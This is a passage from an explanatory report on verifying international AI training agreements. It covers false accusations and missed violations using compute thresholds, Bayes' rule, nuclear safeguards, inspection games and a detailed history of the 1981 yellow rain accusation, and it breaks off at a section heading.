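# False accusations and missed violations in verifying AI agreements: lessons from chemical and biological arms control

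## What counts as a false positive or a false negative in verifying an agreement?

In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of attacking people in Southeast Asia with toxins. Scientists later traced the best-known physical evidence, the yellow spots known as "yellow rain", to wild bee droppings. Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons in 2013 and hosted inspectors for years afterwards, yet chemical munitions turned up there in 2026.

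The checkers who verify an arms agreement can make two kinds of error. They can condemn a state that kept the rules, which is a false positive, or miss one that broke them, which is a false negative. Governments and researchers now discuss agreements on the training of the most powerful AI systems, and any such agreement would run both risks. The chemical and biological record is useful here because it covers a century and concerns equipment that mostly has peaceful uses. A fermenter can grow vaccine or anthrax, and a pesticide plant has much of what a nerve agent plant needs. Similarly, the chips that train a new AI model can also run a chatbot or a weather forecast.

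### The two errors

A false positive is a finding that a party broke the rules when it did not. A false negative is a failure to find a violation that took place. Both definitions depend on what the party actually did, which may stay hidden for decades, so nobody can reliably count the errors as they happen. The finding can come from an international body or from a single government. In 1981, the government that made the accusation had also judged the evidence for it.

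Warning signs often have innocent causes. Such a sign is a false alarm, and it leads to a false positive only if a government wrongly concludes from it that another state has broken the agreement. Suppose a satellite detects a lot of waste heat from a building that appears on no list of data centres. The worried government asks about it in private, the host arranges a visit, and the visitors find a bitcoin mine. This is only a false alarm. The checks worked, though they took some staff time and probably caused some irritation. Now suppose the same government doesn't ask, and announces at a press conference that its rival is running a secret AI project. The evidence is the same, but this time the government has made a false finding. The finding is hard to take back, because the accused state has to prove that something did not happen and the officials who made the charge have staked their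 reputations on it.

A false positive can be private, though publicity makes it worse. A government might wrongly conclude in secret that its rival is cheating and quietly start to cheat as well. The rival never hears the charge, so it can't answer it. *AI needs trust*, a September 2026 commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, addresses this danger, arguing that signatories who cannot verify compliance have an incentive to assume the worst of each other and cheat in turn.

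Inspectors can also finish without finding a violation, in which case the result is either "not proven" or "cleared". "Not proven" means that the evidence fell short of the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be before a body may state a finding. "Cleared" means that the evidence positively supports compliance, for example, because the inspectors have accounted for every chip and the logs match. An accused state will tend to present "not proven" as an acquittal, while its accuser will tend to take it to mean that the state is guilty and hid the violation well.

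| What the checkers conclude | If the party kept the rules | If the party broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | False positive | Correct finding |
| Not proven | No error, but suspicion remains | False negative |
| Cleared | Correct finding | False negative, plus a false assurance |

The bottom right corner is the worst outcome for the other side, because people stop looking once they believe a matter is closed. A false negative can also be temporary. If inspectors discover a secret training run two years after it ended, the checks eventually succeeded, but the other side had a false negative for those two years, and the model was already in use.

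Verifiers can reduce one kind of error by tolerating more of the other, or reduce both by investigating more closely, which has its own drawbacks. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article on what arms control can teach about AI, describes the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so an earthquake could raise a false alarm and a test could pass for an earthquake. On-site inspections would help with the doubtful cases, but they would also give inspectors a chance to spy. Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers reflected how much remaining uncertainty each government thought it could accept, rather than a technical finding by seismologists. The treaty that the powers signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

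### What the chemical and biological treaties forbid

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. It does not ban making or storing them, and many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind when they joined. It created no body to check whether members complied.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons to deliver them. Its list of prohibitions does not include use, but the members have since agreed that the convention covers it. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 forbids its members to develop, make, hold, transfer or use chemical weapons, and requires them to declare and destroy any they have.

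The chemical and biological weapons conventions both define violations by purpose. An inspector who finds a tank of growth medium or a drum of precursor chemical has found a violation only if the owner intends to make a weapon with it, or has far more than any peaceful use could explain. Inspectors can therefore miss a violation because a guilty owner has prepared an innocent explanation, or accuse an innocent owner who hasn't kept the records to show peaceful use.

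Only the CWC has an inspectorate. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to sites that members have declared, and any member may request a short-notice challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory. The BWC has a small support office, and its members can complain to the UN Security Council, where five states hold a veto. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the BWC, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Accusations about biological weapons have therefore come mostly from governments and their intelligence services, with no standing body of inspectors to confirm them or clear the accused.

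### Chips, data centres, training runs and thresholds

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions or more adjustable numbers. A training run is the process that sets these numbers. A computer passes large amounts of text or other data through the model, measures how far off the output is, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats this, often for weeks or months. Each step is simple arithmetic, but there is an enormous amount of it. AI chips are processors that do very many multiplications and additions at once. A data centre is a building or campus that houses thousands of these chips, along with their power supply, cooling and the fast cables that connect them.

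Compute is the processing work that chips do, measured in chip-hours or in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation on numbers with a decimal point. A compute threshold is the total at which a rule starts to apply. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has one of 10^26.

Reaching the larger figure, 10^26 operations, would take roughly 29 days on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used chip from 2022. Each H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, and real training runs get well below that peak. At an assumed 40% of peak, the 100,000 chips together do 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 after 2.5 million seconds.

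The same calculation shows how an honest observer could go wrong. Suppose the observer knows only that 100,000 such chips were used for one training run for 25 days. At 30% of peak, the total is about 6.5 × 10^25, well under the threshold. At 50%, it is about 1.1 × 10^26, which is over, so a yes or no based on that evidence would be a guess.

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives three reasons to check compute, even though people are worried about what the models can do. The most advanced models need a great deal of compute, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Chips are physical, so outsiders can spot, count and withhold them, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. Few companies are involved, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. According to the brief, current methods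 are inadequate for showing another party what goes on inside a model.

So a compute rule is a rough proxy for danger, since a modest training run might produce a harmful model and a giant one might produce a harmless model. Neither case would be a verification error, because false positives and false negatives are errors about whether a party broke the rule, not about whether the rule was a good one.

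### A reference agreement

Daley's article also provides a specific rule for testing these ideas, in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance every training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers. Such a run is forbidden unless its owner has declared it and it is monitored. In this report, "the reference agreement" means this arrangement between any two rival states.

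Under a notification rule, either side may train as large a model as it likes, provided the other side knows. Daley calls this warning, and considers it a weaker bargain than a limit on capability but still useful, since it can make surprises less damaging. The Lowy Institute gives a stricter example, a ceiling on the compute that anyone may use to train new models. Both rules require somebody to look for hidden runs, but under a ceiling a declared run can also be a violation.

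In rough outline, national law would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that show any tampering. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive a narrow set of those records and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If something pointed to a breach, the secretariat would ask for managed access, an inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what happens after one.

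A false positive might be a finding of secret training when the chips were serving customers or running a physics simulation. A false negative might be a missed training run that a laboratory had spread over several small sites or moved to rented chips in a third country, a workaround the UN Scientific Advisory Board also mentions. Daley notes that a real system would need help from other states that host chips and cloud services.

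What counts as an error will depend heavily on how the agreement defines "significant breach". Suppose a laboratory plans a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP under a threshold of 10^26, lets it go on longer than intended, and ends at 1.1 × 10^26 without telling anyone. A finding that an undeclared run took place would be correct, but a finding that the government concealed a run would be a false positive. If a laboratory instead trains a model in two stages that each stay under the threshold, two honest inspectors could disagree about whether a violation occurred, unless the text says how to add up connected runs. The secretariat also has to establish what the chips were doing, as well as how much, because the threshold applies to training. A compute threshold therefore still depends partly on purpose, though it looks simpler than the purpose tests of the chemical and biological conventions.

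Daley's example openly assumes that both states expect AI development to continue, that neither thinks a small lead would turn into a lasting monopoly, and that the harm from an emergency race to catch up would outweigh the gains from secrecy. If a big enough lead were decisive, the state in front would have no reason to sign. Daley assumes this condition holds without trying to prove it, and it is probably the shakiest part of the comparison with chemical weapons, which many states could give up without feeling much weaker. Daley calls the parallel with arms control "methodological, not strategic". Daley's main concern is that the access which reassures one side also exposes the other's secrets, so progress on one problem can make another worse.

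### The diplomatic position in December 2026

No agreement of this kind exists, and the two states that would matter most, the United States and China, have only just begun to talk. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the planned September meeting as their first official talks devoted only to AI since Donald Trump returned to office. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the meeting had taken place by 24 September, while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public.

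President Xi Jinping was in Washington that same week. AI is the seventh item in China's official list of results, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two countries agreed to set up a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with a further exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House published the same two commitments. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, saw no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis* that it ended without a formal AI agreement.

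The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a dialogue that would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump afterwards spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Bessent said on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America found no mention of that agreement in the written statements from the talks, and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).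 An incident channel could be a good place to settle a false alarm in private, but it gives neither side the right to inspect anything.

The United Nations is at an even earlier stage. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks that would include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted the framework within a year, but he leaves office at the end of December. A day after the Barbados speech, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported, he told the Security Council that states should agree on common methods to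 evaluate and verify risks, which means they have not yet done so. France sponsored the Paris Call, a November declaration on AI safety that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders backed, by Emmanuel Macron's count. The Next Web reported that the declaration set no common risk limits and that neither the United States nor China signed it.

As of 5 December 2026, no international AI agreement in force gives inspectors access to another state's data centres. Experts disagree about how soon one could. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort to build and install the equipment. For checks built into the chips, the opinions given to the UN Scientific Advisory Board ranged from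 two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. The Board expected that any early system would have to begin with self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails.

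## Why can accurate tests still produce mostly wrong accusations?

Suppose the reference agreement covers 200 data centres, of which two are running undeclared training and 198 are following the rules. Inspectors apply the same test to every site, perhaps an analysis of power use. The test flags 90% of sites in violation and 5% of honest ones. On average, it flags 1.8 sites in violation and 9.9 honest ones, so a government that made an accusation on every flag would be wrong about 85% of the time.

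The cause is the low base rate, the share of sites in violation before testing. Here it is 1%, so there are 99 honest sites for every one in violation, and even a small error rate can flag more honest sites than there are violations.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the general result. Let V stand for a violation, H for an honest site, and E for a piece of evidence, such as a flag. Then:

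P(V given E) = P(E given V) × P(V) / P(E)

The same formula holds with H in place of V. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(E), the overall chance of seeing the evidence, and leaves a simpler rule:

odds of violation after the evidence = odds before it × P(E given V) / P(E given H)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence is with a violation than without one. In the example, the odds of a violation start at 2 to 198, or 1 to 99. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, so the odds after a flag are 18 to 99, a probability of 15%.

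The likelihood ratio depends on the test, but the observer's prior beliefs about the other side set the starting odds. O'Neill (1991) applied Bayes' rule to Cold War treaty disputes in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, and noted that two groups with different starting odds could agree on the evidence, reason correctly, and still disagree about whether the Soviet Union was cheating.

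| Share of sites in violation before testing | Chance that a flagged site is in violation | Chance after flags from two independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 77% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% |
| 50% | 95% | 99.7% |

Software for detecting AI-written text has the same problem. In an example from *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a batch includes 9,900 essays written by people, and a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate wrongly flags about 495 of them. Only about 16% of its flags are correct. In a batch with a larger share of AI-written essays, 95% of the same detector's flags are correct.

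The starting odds are hard to settle, partly because a cheat can exploit them. In 1979, an American satellite recorded a flash near southern Africa that could have been a nuclear explosion. Some people doubted that it was a nuclear test because the sea there is unusually rough, which makes it a poor place for one. O'Neill asked whether a state that wanted to hide a test might choose the site for that reason.

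### A second test

A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's, meaning that an honest site that set off the first test is no more likely than any other honest site to set off the second. With the same error rates, two flags have a combined likelihood ratio of 18 × 18 = 324. The odds of a real violation become 324 to 99, which raises the chance to about 77%. But requiring two flags misses more violators, because only 81% of them will set off both tests.

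Now suppose that both tests rely on power use, and that the honest sites the first one flags are bitcoin mines, whose steady load looks like training. If the second test flags exactly the same sites, its likelihood ratio is 1, and the chance of a violation stays at 15%. If the second test repeats half of the first one's mistakes, a site flagged by both has only about a 25% chance of being in violation.

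*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) proposes a way to check that no satellite carries a nuclear weapon. An inspecting spacecraft would direct a beam at each satellite and look for signs of fission, with a 90% chance of detecting a single warhead and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. The paper estimates at most about 10 false alarms, which implies up to 10,000 satellites. If one of them carried a warhead, a flag would be right only about 8% of the time. Under the plan, inspectors would therefore examine each flagged satellite again, from closer or with a higher dose. This should correct errors caused by a weak signal, but it is less likely to correct a flaw in the method, since both inspections use the same physics.

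### Moving the threshold

Most tests produce a measurement, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a flag. Suppose that the readings at honest sites and at violating sites follow two bell curves of equal width, which overlap just enough to give the 90% and 5% in the example. The inspectors can then change both error rates by moving the threshold, using the same equipment.

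| False-alarm rate | Violations flagged | False flags among 198 honest sites | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 39.6 | 5% |
| 5% | 90% | 9.9 | 15% |
| 1% | 73% | 2.0 | 42% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 0.2 | 81% |

A stricter threshold makes each flag more likely to be correct but lets more cheaters through. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which depends in turn on how inspectors will respond to a flag.

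O'Neill draws this trade-off as a curve, with the false-alarm rate on one axis and the detection rate on the other. The curve runs from never accusing anyone to always accusing. Its slope at any point is the likelihood ratio of evidence that just meets the threshold for an accusation. Inspectors can move along the curve by changing the threshold, but only better information, such as data from a new sensor, shifts the curve itself.

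A test's detection rate alone is a poor measure of how good the test is. In 1979, US Defense Secretary Harold Brown described a scale on which verification was "high confidence" if it had at least a 90% chance of detecting a violation. O'Neill points out that a government could score 100% by always declaring a violation, however weak the evidence.

A fixed limit on false alarms can help a cheating state avoid detection. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) studies how inspectors could use antineutrinos, particles that reactors give off, to check that a state has not diverted fuel from its naval reactors. The inspectors keep false alarms below 5%, but the host state can choose an arrangement that forces them to set the alarm threshold as high as possible, which lowers their chance of detecting a diversion.

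### Detection and false-alarm rates in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It chooses its error rates before it analyses the data. The 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary gives 1% as a typical false-alarm probability, kept low because inspectors must investigate every discrepancy. The IAEA commonly uses detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%. Inspectors usually try to detect the loss of one "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

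Inspectors cannot measure everything, so the chance of detection they aim for determines how many items they sample. The IAEA formula is n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where n is the number of items to sample, N is the total number of items, β is the acceptable chance of missing a diversion, and D is the number of items a cheat would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity. If a store has 100 containers, each holding 2 kg of plutonium, a cheat would need to empty four. Inspectors must measure 44 containers for a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four, 16 for a 50% chance, and 6 for a 20% chance. Actual detection may be lower, because inspectors also have to recognise a falsified container when they measure it.

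Plants that handle powders and liquids are harder to check because their accounts never balance exactly. The IAEA typically treats a shortfall as significant when it exceeds two or three standard deviations of the expected measurement error. If one standard deviation at a plant is 3 kg of plutonium, a threshold of two standard deviations is 6 kg, and an 8 kg diversion would trigger an alarm about 75% of the time. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations, or 9 kg, would reduce the chance of detecting the same diversion to about 37%, but it would also reduce false alarms from about 4.6% of honest accounts to 0.3%.

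This kind of alarm leads to more measurements and questions for the operator, so the false alarms that come with a low base rate mostly take up the agency's staff time. The same error rates would do much more damage if every alarm were announced publicly before any follow-up.

### The weakest route

The sampling formula works for material that a state has declared, but not for a secret plant, where the containers are not on any list. *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* (Arno, 2022) notes that safeguards are intended to cover every plausible path to a bomb, including those through clandestine facilities.

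*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why coverage matters. It divides the checking of large-scale AI computing into four tasks: confirming that declared work is what its owner claims, confirming that it obeys the rules, finding undeclared work in declared data centres, and finding undeclared data centres. A violator needs to get past only one of these checks, and a rational violator will pick the one least likely to catch it, so the detection probability of the whole regime is roughly that of its weakest check. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations at three of the tasks but only 30% of hidden data centres, the regime's detection probability is about 30%, and raising the other three rates to 99% would hardly change it.

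A state might avoid the weakest route because it is too expensive, as building a secret data centre could be. It might also commit small violations along several routes that add up to a large one. Baker and colleagues suggest guarding against such accumulation by setting the threshold for each task below the threshold for the whole agreement.

An honest state has to pass every check, so if it faces four independent checks with a 5% false-alarm rate each, it has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Adding a check on a route that is already well guarded can therefore increase false alarms while barely improving detection.

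### Inspection games

Game theorists have studied how cheats and inspectors respond to each other since the test-ban talks of the early 1960s. In the RAND study *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) looked at how an inspector should use a fixed number of inspections on a series of events, such as earth tremors that might be nuclear tests.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives the simplest version of the game, in which inspectors check tickets on Munich's public transport. A passenger who cares only about money will buy a ticket if the chance of an inspection times the fine exceeds the fare. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, inspectors need to check slightly more than one passenger in twenty.

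In the arms control version, a state that complies gets nothing, a state that cheats successfully gains d, and a state that the inspectors catch loses b. If p is the detection probability, inspection deters cheating when:

p × b > (1 − p) × d

If the penalty is twice the gain, the probability of detection, p, must exceed one third to deter a violation. This assumes that a state loses its gain once inspectors catch it, but a state that had secretly trained a powerful AI model would probably still have the model. The ticket rule then applies, so p times the penalty must exceed the gain. With the same penalty, p must exceed one half. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, even certain detection is not enough under this rule.

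False alarms weaken deterrence because they make honesty less attractive. Suppose a state gains 1 if it cheats undetected and loses 2 if it is caught, and the detection probability is 40%. Cheating then has an expected value of −0.2, so the state should comply if complying is worth 0. But if an honest state also has a 15% chance of losing 1.5 to a false alarm, complying has an expected value of −0.225, and cheating becomes the better choice.

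An inspector who expects the state to comply also expects checking to produce only false alarms, so the inspector is tempted to stop, and then the state is tempted to cheat. Avenhaus shows that the inspector can avoid this by always checking and credibly committing in advance to a particular false-alarm rate. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) calls this leadership. O'Neill doubts that governments can make such a promise, because keeping it would sometimes mean accusing a state they believed innocent and damaging a treaty they wanted to keep. A promise to inspect whenever a reading crosses an agreed line seems much easier to keep than a promise to accuse.

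A better test also gives the other side less reason to cheat, which lowers the base rate and can make a larger share of accusations false. O'Neill compares a poor test, which catches 30% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of honest behaviour, with a better one that catches 76% and wrongly flags 10%. In the model, the better test cuts the probability of cheating from 53% to 12%, but only 50% of its flags are correct, compared with 63% for the poor test. The inspecting government is still better off with the better test. The values are invented, so the example shows only that this can happen, but it does mean that a run of doubtful alarms is not good evidence of a bad verification system.

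Detection also has to come in time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a critical time within which inspectors must discover a violation for the agreement to meet its aims. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies a similar idea to a pause in frontier AI development by two rival countries. In the main example, a country that detects its rival's secret progress within 12 months can restart its own programme and recover its position. A 32% chance of detection within that window is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time.

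A government worried about a reckless rival, or unsure of its own estimate of the rival's motives, would want better odds than that. By Gan's formula, reducing the chance of a successful breakout to 10% takes about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would pay for in the example. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration. The window also shrinks as computing power grows.

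Some officials and political scientists have objected to inspection games because the models assume that a state might break a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that analysts can show that compliance is a state's best choice only by comparing it with cheating. The models' omissions are a more serious limitation. Avenhaus's version ignores the cost of inspections and assumes that both sides' gains and losses are known. Gan's leaves out the security risks of letting a rival's inspectors in. It also assumes that every finding is true and public, so it cannot represent a false accusation, or a government that detects cheating through a secret source and cannot reveal how it knows.

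The penalty is also an assumption. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, ends its analysis at the detection of a violation and does not specify what response would deter one. In the inspection game, no detection rate can deter cheating if the penalty is zero.

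## Why did the United States accuse the Soviet Union of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia?

American officials accused the Soviet Union of toxin warfare because refugees from Laos and Cambodia described poison falling from aircraft, and a university laboratory then reported a toxin that seemed to explain their symptoms. Government laboratories could not confirm the finding, and the yellow material that refugees handed over turned out to be the droppings of wild bees. Some of the officials involved still believed the accusation decades later.

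### The refugees' reports

The Hmong are a highland people of Laos and neighbouring countries. From 1960 the CIA secretly recruited many of them to fight the Laotian communists and the North Vietnamese. After the Americans left in 1975, some Hmong fought on, and their villages came under heavy attack from the ground and the air. By 1983, tens of thousands had fled to camps in Thailand. In Cambodia, Vietnam overthrew Pol Pot's communist regime, the Khmer Rouge, whose soldiers kept fighting near the Thai border. The Hmong and the Khmer Rouge both said that their enemies were using chemical weapons.

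*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) gives the fullest account of what followed. Its co-author Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, was the charge's leading critic. Staff at the US embassy in Bangkok first cabled the stories to Washington in September 1978, warning that they were "raw information rather than confirmed fact". In June 1979, two American officials interviewed 22 Hmong refugees in Thailand. Nineteen described a yellowish agent. Refugees said it fell like rain, and two handed over leaves with yellow spots about 3 millimetres across.

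By the end of 1981, there were reports of 260 attacks and at least 6,500 deaths in Laos, and 124 attacks and 981 deaths in Cambodia, according to *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001), a history that presents both sides. No Western observer had seen any of these attacks.

President Carter's administration protested to Laos, Vietnam and the Soviet Union in 1979, and in December 1980 the UN General Assembly voted for an investigation. Laos and Vietnam refused to let the UN experts in, so the experts could rely only on interviews with refugees. Two years later they reported that they "could not state that these allegations had been proven" but could not disregard the circumstantial evidence.

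### A leaf sample and a speech

US Army chemists had tested the yellow material for known chemical agents and found none. The symptoms, especially the heavy bleeding that some refugees described, did not fit a known agent either. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, a toxicologist in Army medical intelligence, suggested trichothecenes, a family of poisons made by moulds that grow on grain. They blister the skin, cause vomiting and can lead to internal bleeding. Soviet scientists had studied them closely after mouldy grain killed thousands of peasants in 1944.

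That month a leaf and stem sample from Cambodia went to Chester Mirocha's laboratory at the University of Minnesota, which reported finding three trichothecenes in it. Mirocha reported finding none in a control sample, a comparable one from a place where nobody suspected an attack.

The origin of the Cambodian sample was unclear, according to *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987). A Thai army officer had given it to an American embassy official in March. It reportedly came from an area where Khmer Rouge soldiers had fallen ill after drinking the water, but the soldiers had seen no aircraft spraying or chemical shells. A State Department doctor who examined patients attributed their illness to chronic malaria or other natural disease, possibly with battle fatigue. The sample reached Watson with a note that mould was growing on it, and moulds make trichothecenes.

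Watson sent the result to other intelligence agencies on 17 August. Two weeks later the office of Richard Burt, a senior State Department official, asked for a version it could make public. Watson and others thought releasing it without further tests was "ill-advised", but agreed after hearing that the news would break anyway. Burt then advised Secretary of State Alexander Haig to keep the finding from the press for a few days, to secure "the maximum impact".

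Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced the accusation in West Berlin on 13 September 1981. He said there was now physical evidence of "three potent mycotoxins" (fungal poisons) that were not native to the region. The evidence was a single leaf and stem sample that no second laboratory had checked.

A US intelligence estimate of February 1982 called the case "thoroughly convincing" but short of scientific proof. Haig sent Congress a report in March, and Haig's successor, Shultz (1982), sent a second in November, *Chemical Warfare in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan*. Shultz wrote that the Soviet Union and its allies were still using toxins, in Afghanistan as well as Southeast Asia, and that American analysts had found trichothecenes in victims' blood, urine and tissue. If so, the Soviet Union was violating both the Geneva Protocol and the BWC.

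### Pollen and bees

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, examined some of the yellow material under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. American laboratories had been testing the material since 1979 without discovering this. Government scientists in several countries later examined at least 100 samples, and all of them consisted mainly of pollen.

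At a press briefing that November, Watson and Gary Crocker, a State Department intelligence officer, said the weapon's makers had added pollen on purpose, because the grains were the right size to lodge in the lungs once the spray had dried and people kicked up the dust. Watson called the weapon a "very clever, clever mixture". But the dried spots did not tend to turn into dust.

Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen in the spots came from plant families common in Southeast Asia, and that no two spots contained the same mixture, even on the same leaf. A weapon made in a Soviet factory would surely be more uniform. In April 1983 Meselson and a colleague held a workshop with government and university experts, including Crocker. At the end, the organisers telephoned Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand. Seeley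 thought the spots were bee droppings. Later tests supported this by showing that the pollen grains in a yellow rain sample were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them.

Nobody knew then whether tropical bees defecated in swarms, so Seeley, Meselson and the Thai bee expert Pongthep Akratanakul investigated in March 1984. Near Chiang Mai they watched great numbers of bees leave their nests and fly too high to be easily seen. Over several minutes the bees left hundreds of thousands of yellow spots on an acre or more of ground. A month later a US government team saw a similar shower of droppings fall on its doctor and interpreter. Hmong refugees who said they had witnessed chemical attacks identified bee droppings on leaves as the poison.

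People had already made the same mistake in peacetime. In 1976 villagers in the Chinese province of Jiangsu saw yellow drops fall from the sky, called them "yellow rain", and in some places refused food and water that the drops might have touched. Scientists from Nanjing University found pollen in the drops and no sign of illness, and concluded that the drops came from bees. Their article came out in 1977, but Western investigators did not learn of it until 1983.

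### The interviews

If the yellow spots were harmless, the refugees' testimony needed another look. An Army medical team had gone to the camps in October 1979 to interview only eyewitnesses and people exposed to the agent, so its Hmong interpreters picked refugees who said they had seen attacks and left out anyone who might have disputed the stories. The questionnaire first asked about the person's health "prior to this incident" and then "Where were you when it happened?" Tucker adds that Hmong military leaders chose some of the witnesses, and that many refugees hoped cooperating would help them gain asylum in the West.

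A joint team from the Defense and State Departments began work in Thailand in November 1983. Unlike the earlier interviewers, it went back to the same witnesses and also questioned other people from their villages. One man had described seeing attacks on a village "with his own eyes". When the team asked how, since he had been fighting in a distant jungle at the time, he said that he had heard about the attacks from others. A woman who had reportedly told a British nurse of falling ill in a chemical attack now denied ever experiencing one. A resistance leader who had lived for eight years on Phu Bia, the mountain where most of the Laotian attacks had supposedly taken place, had seen no sign of chemical weapons.

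The team also examined people who said they had just been gassed. It investigated 36 suspected attacks between December 1983 and June 1984, and none yielded medical evidence of chemical weapons. Doctors attributed the symptoms to smoke, heat, battle fatigue or the blast of shells. In November 1985 the team cabled Washington that its information on yellow rain in Laos was "too incomplete or implausible" to support conclusions. The US government never publicly acknowledged this assessment, and Meselson and Robinson learned of it from declassified telegrams.

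The symptoms reported in the early interviews were inconsistent. Haig's report described a common pattern that matched trichothecene poisoning, but Robinson and colleagues reviewed 217 interviews and found that pattern in five.

Other evidence that chemical attacks should have produced was missing. Refugees collected many samples of the supposed poison, but nobody recovered a chemical shell or rocket. A retired CIA officer who served in the region from 1981 to 1983 wrote that none of the hundreds of Vietnamese soldiers the agency had debriefed knew of anything resembling yellow rain. Haig had cited a Lao pilot who defected and said he had fired rockets that released what he "surmised" was poison, but a US Air Force major had already questioned the pilot and thought poison very unlikely.

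### The laboratory results

The American charge relied almost entirely on trichothecene analyses from Minnesota. Mirocha, Pawlosky and colleagues (1983) reported trichothecene concentrations of up to 143 parts per million in leaves, water and yellow powder, and stated that these toxins did not occur naturally on such material. Watson, who had proposed the toxin hypothesis, co-wrote the paper.

The laboratory had a serious contamination risk. In the previous four years it had published more than twenty papers on work with substantial amounts of trichothecenes, including the ones it now reported finding in trace amounts. Residue on a flask could make a clean sample test positive. Chemists at Porton Down and at the US Army's Chemical Systems Laboratory in Maryland found that they needed new glassware for every analysis.

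The Army laboratory found no trichothecenes in 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks. Porton Down found none in about 50 environmental samples and 20 samples of blood, urine or tissue. Swedish and French defence laboratories also found none. Some of the most useful evidence comes from one yellow powder, C-168-81, because three laboratories tested it. Minnesota had reported its highest readings in this powder, 143 parts per million of a trichothecene called T-2 and 27 parts per million of another. The Army and Porton Down should have been able to detect a few parts per million in their portions, but neither found any trichothecenes.

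Britain, whose ministers had backed the American charge in 1982, was slow to publish its own test results. Porton Down finished its analyses in September 1984, but Parliament did not learn until May 1986 that they were all negative.

### What a positive result was worth

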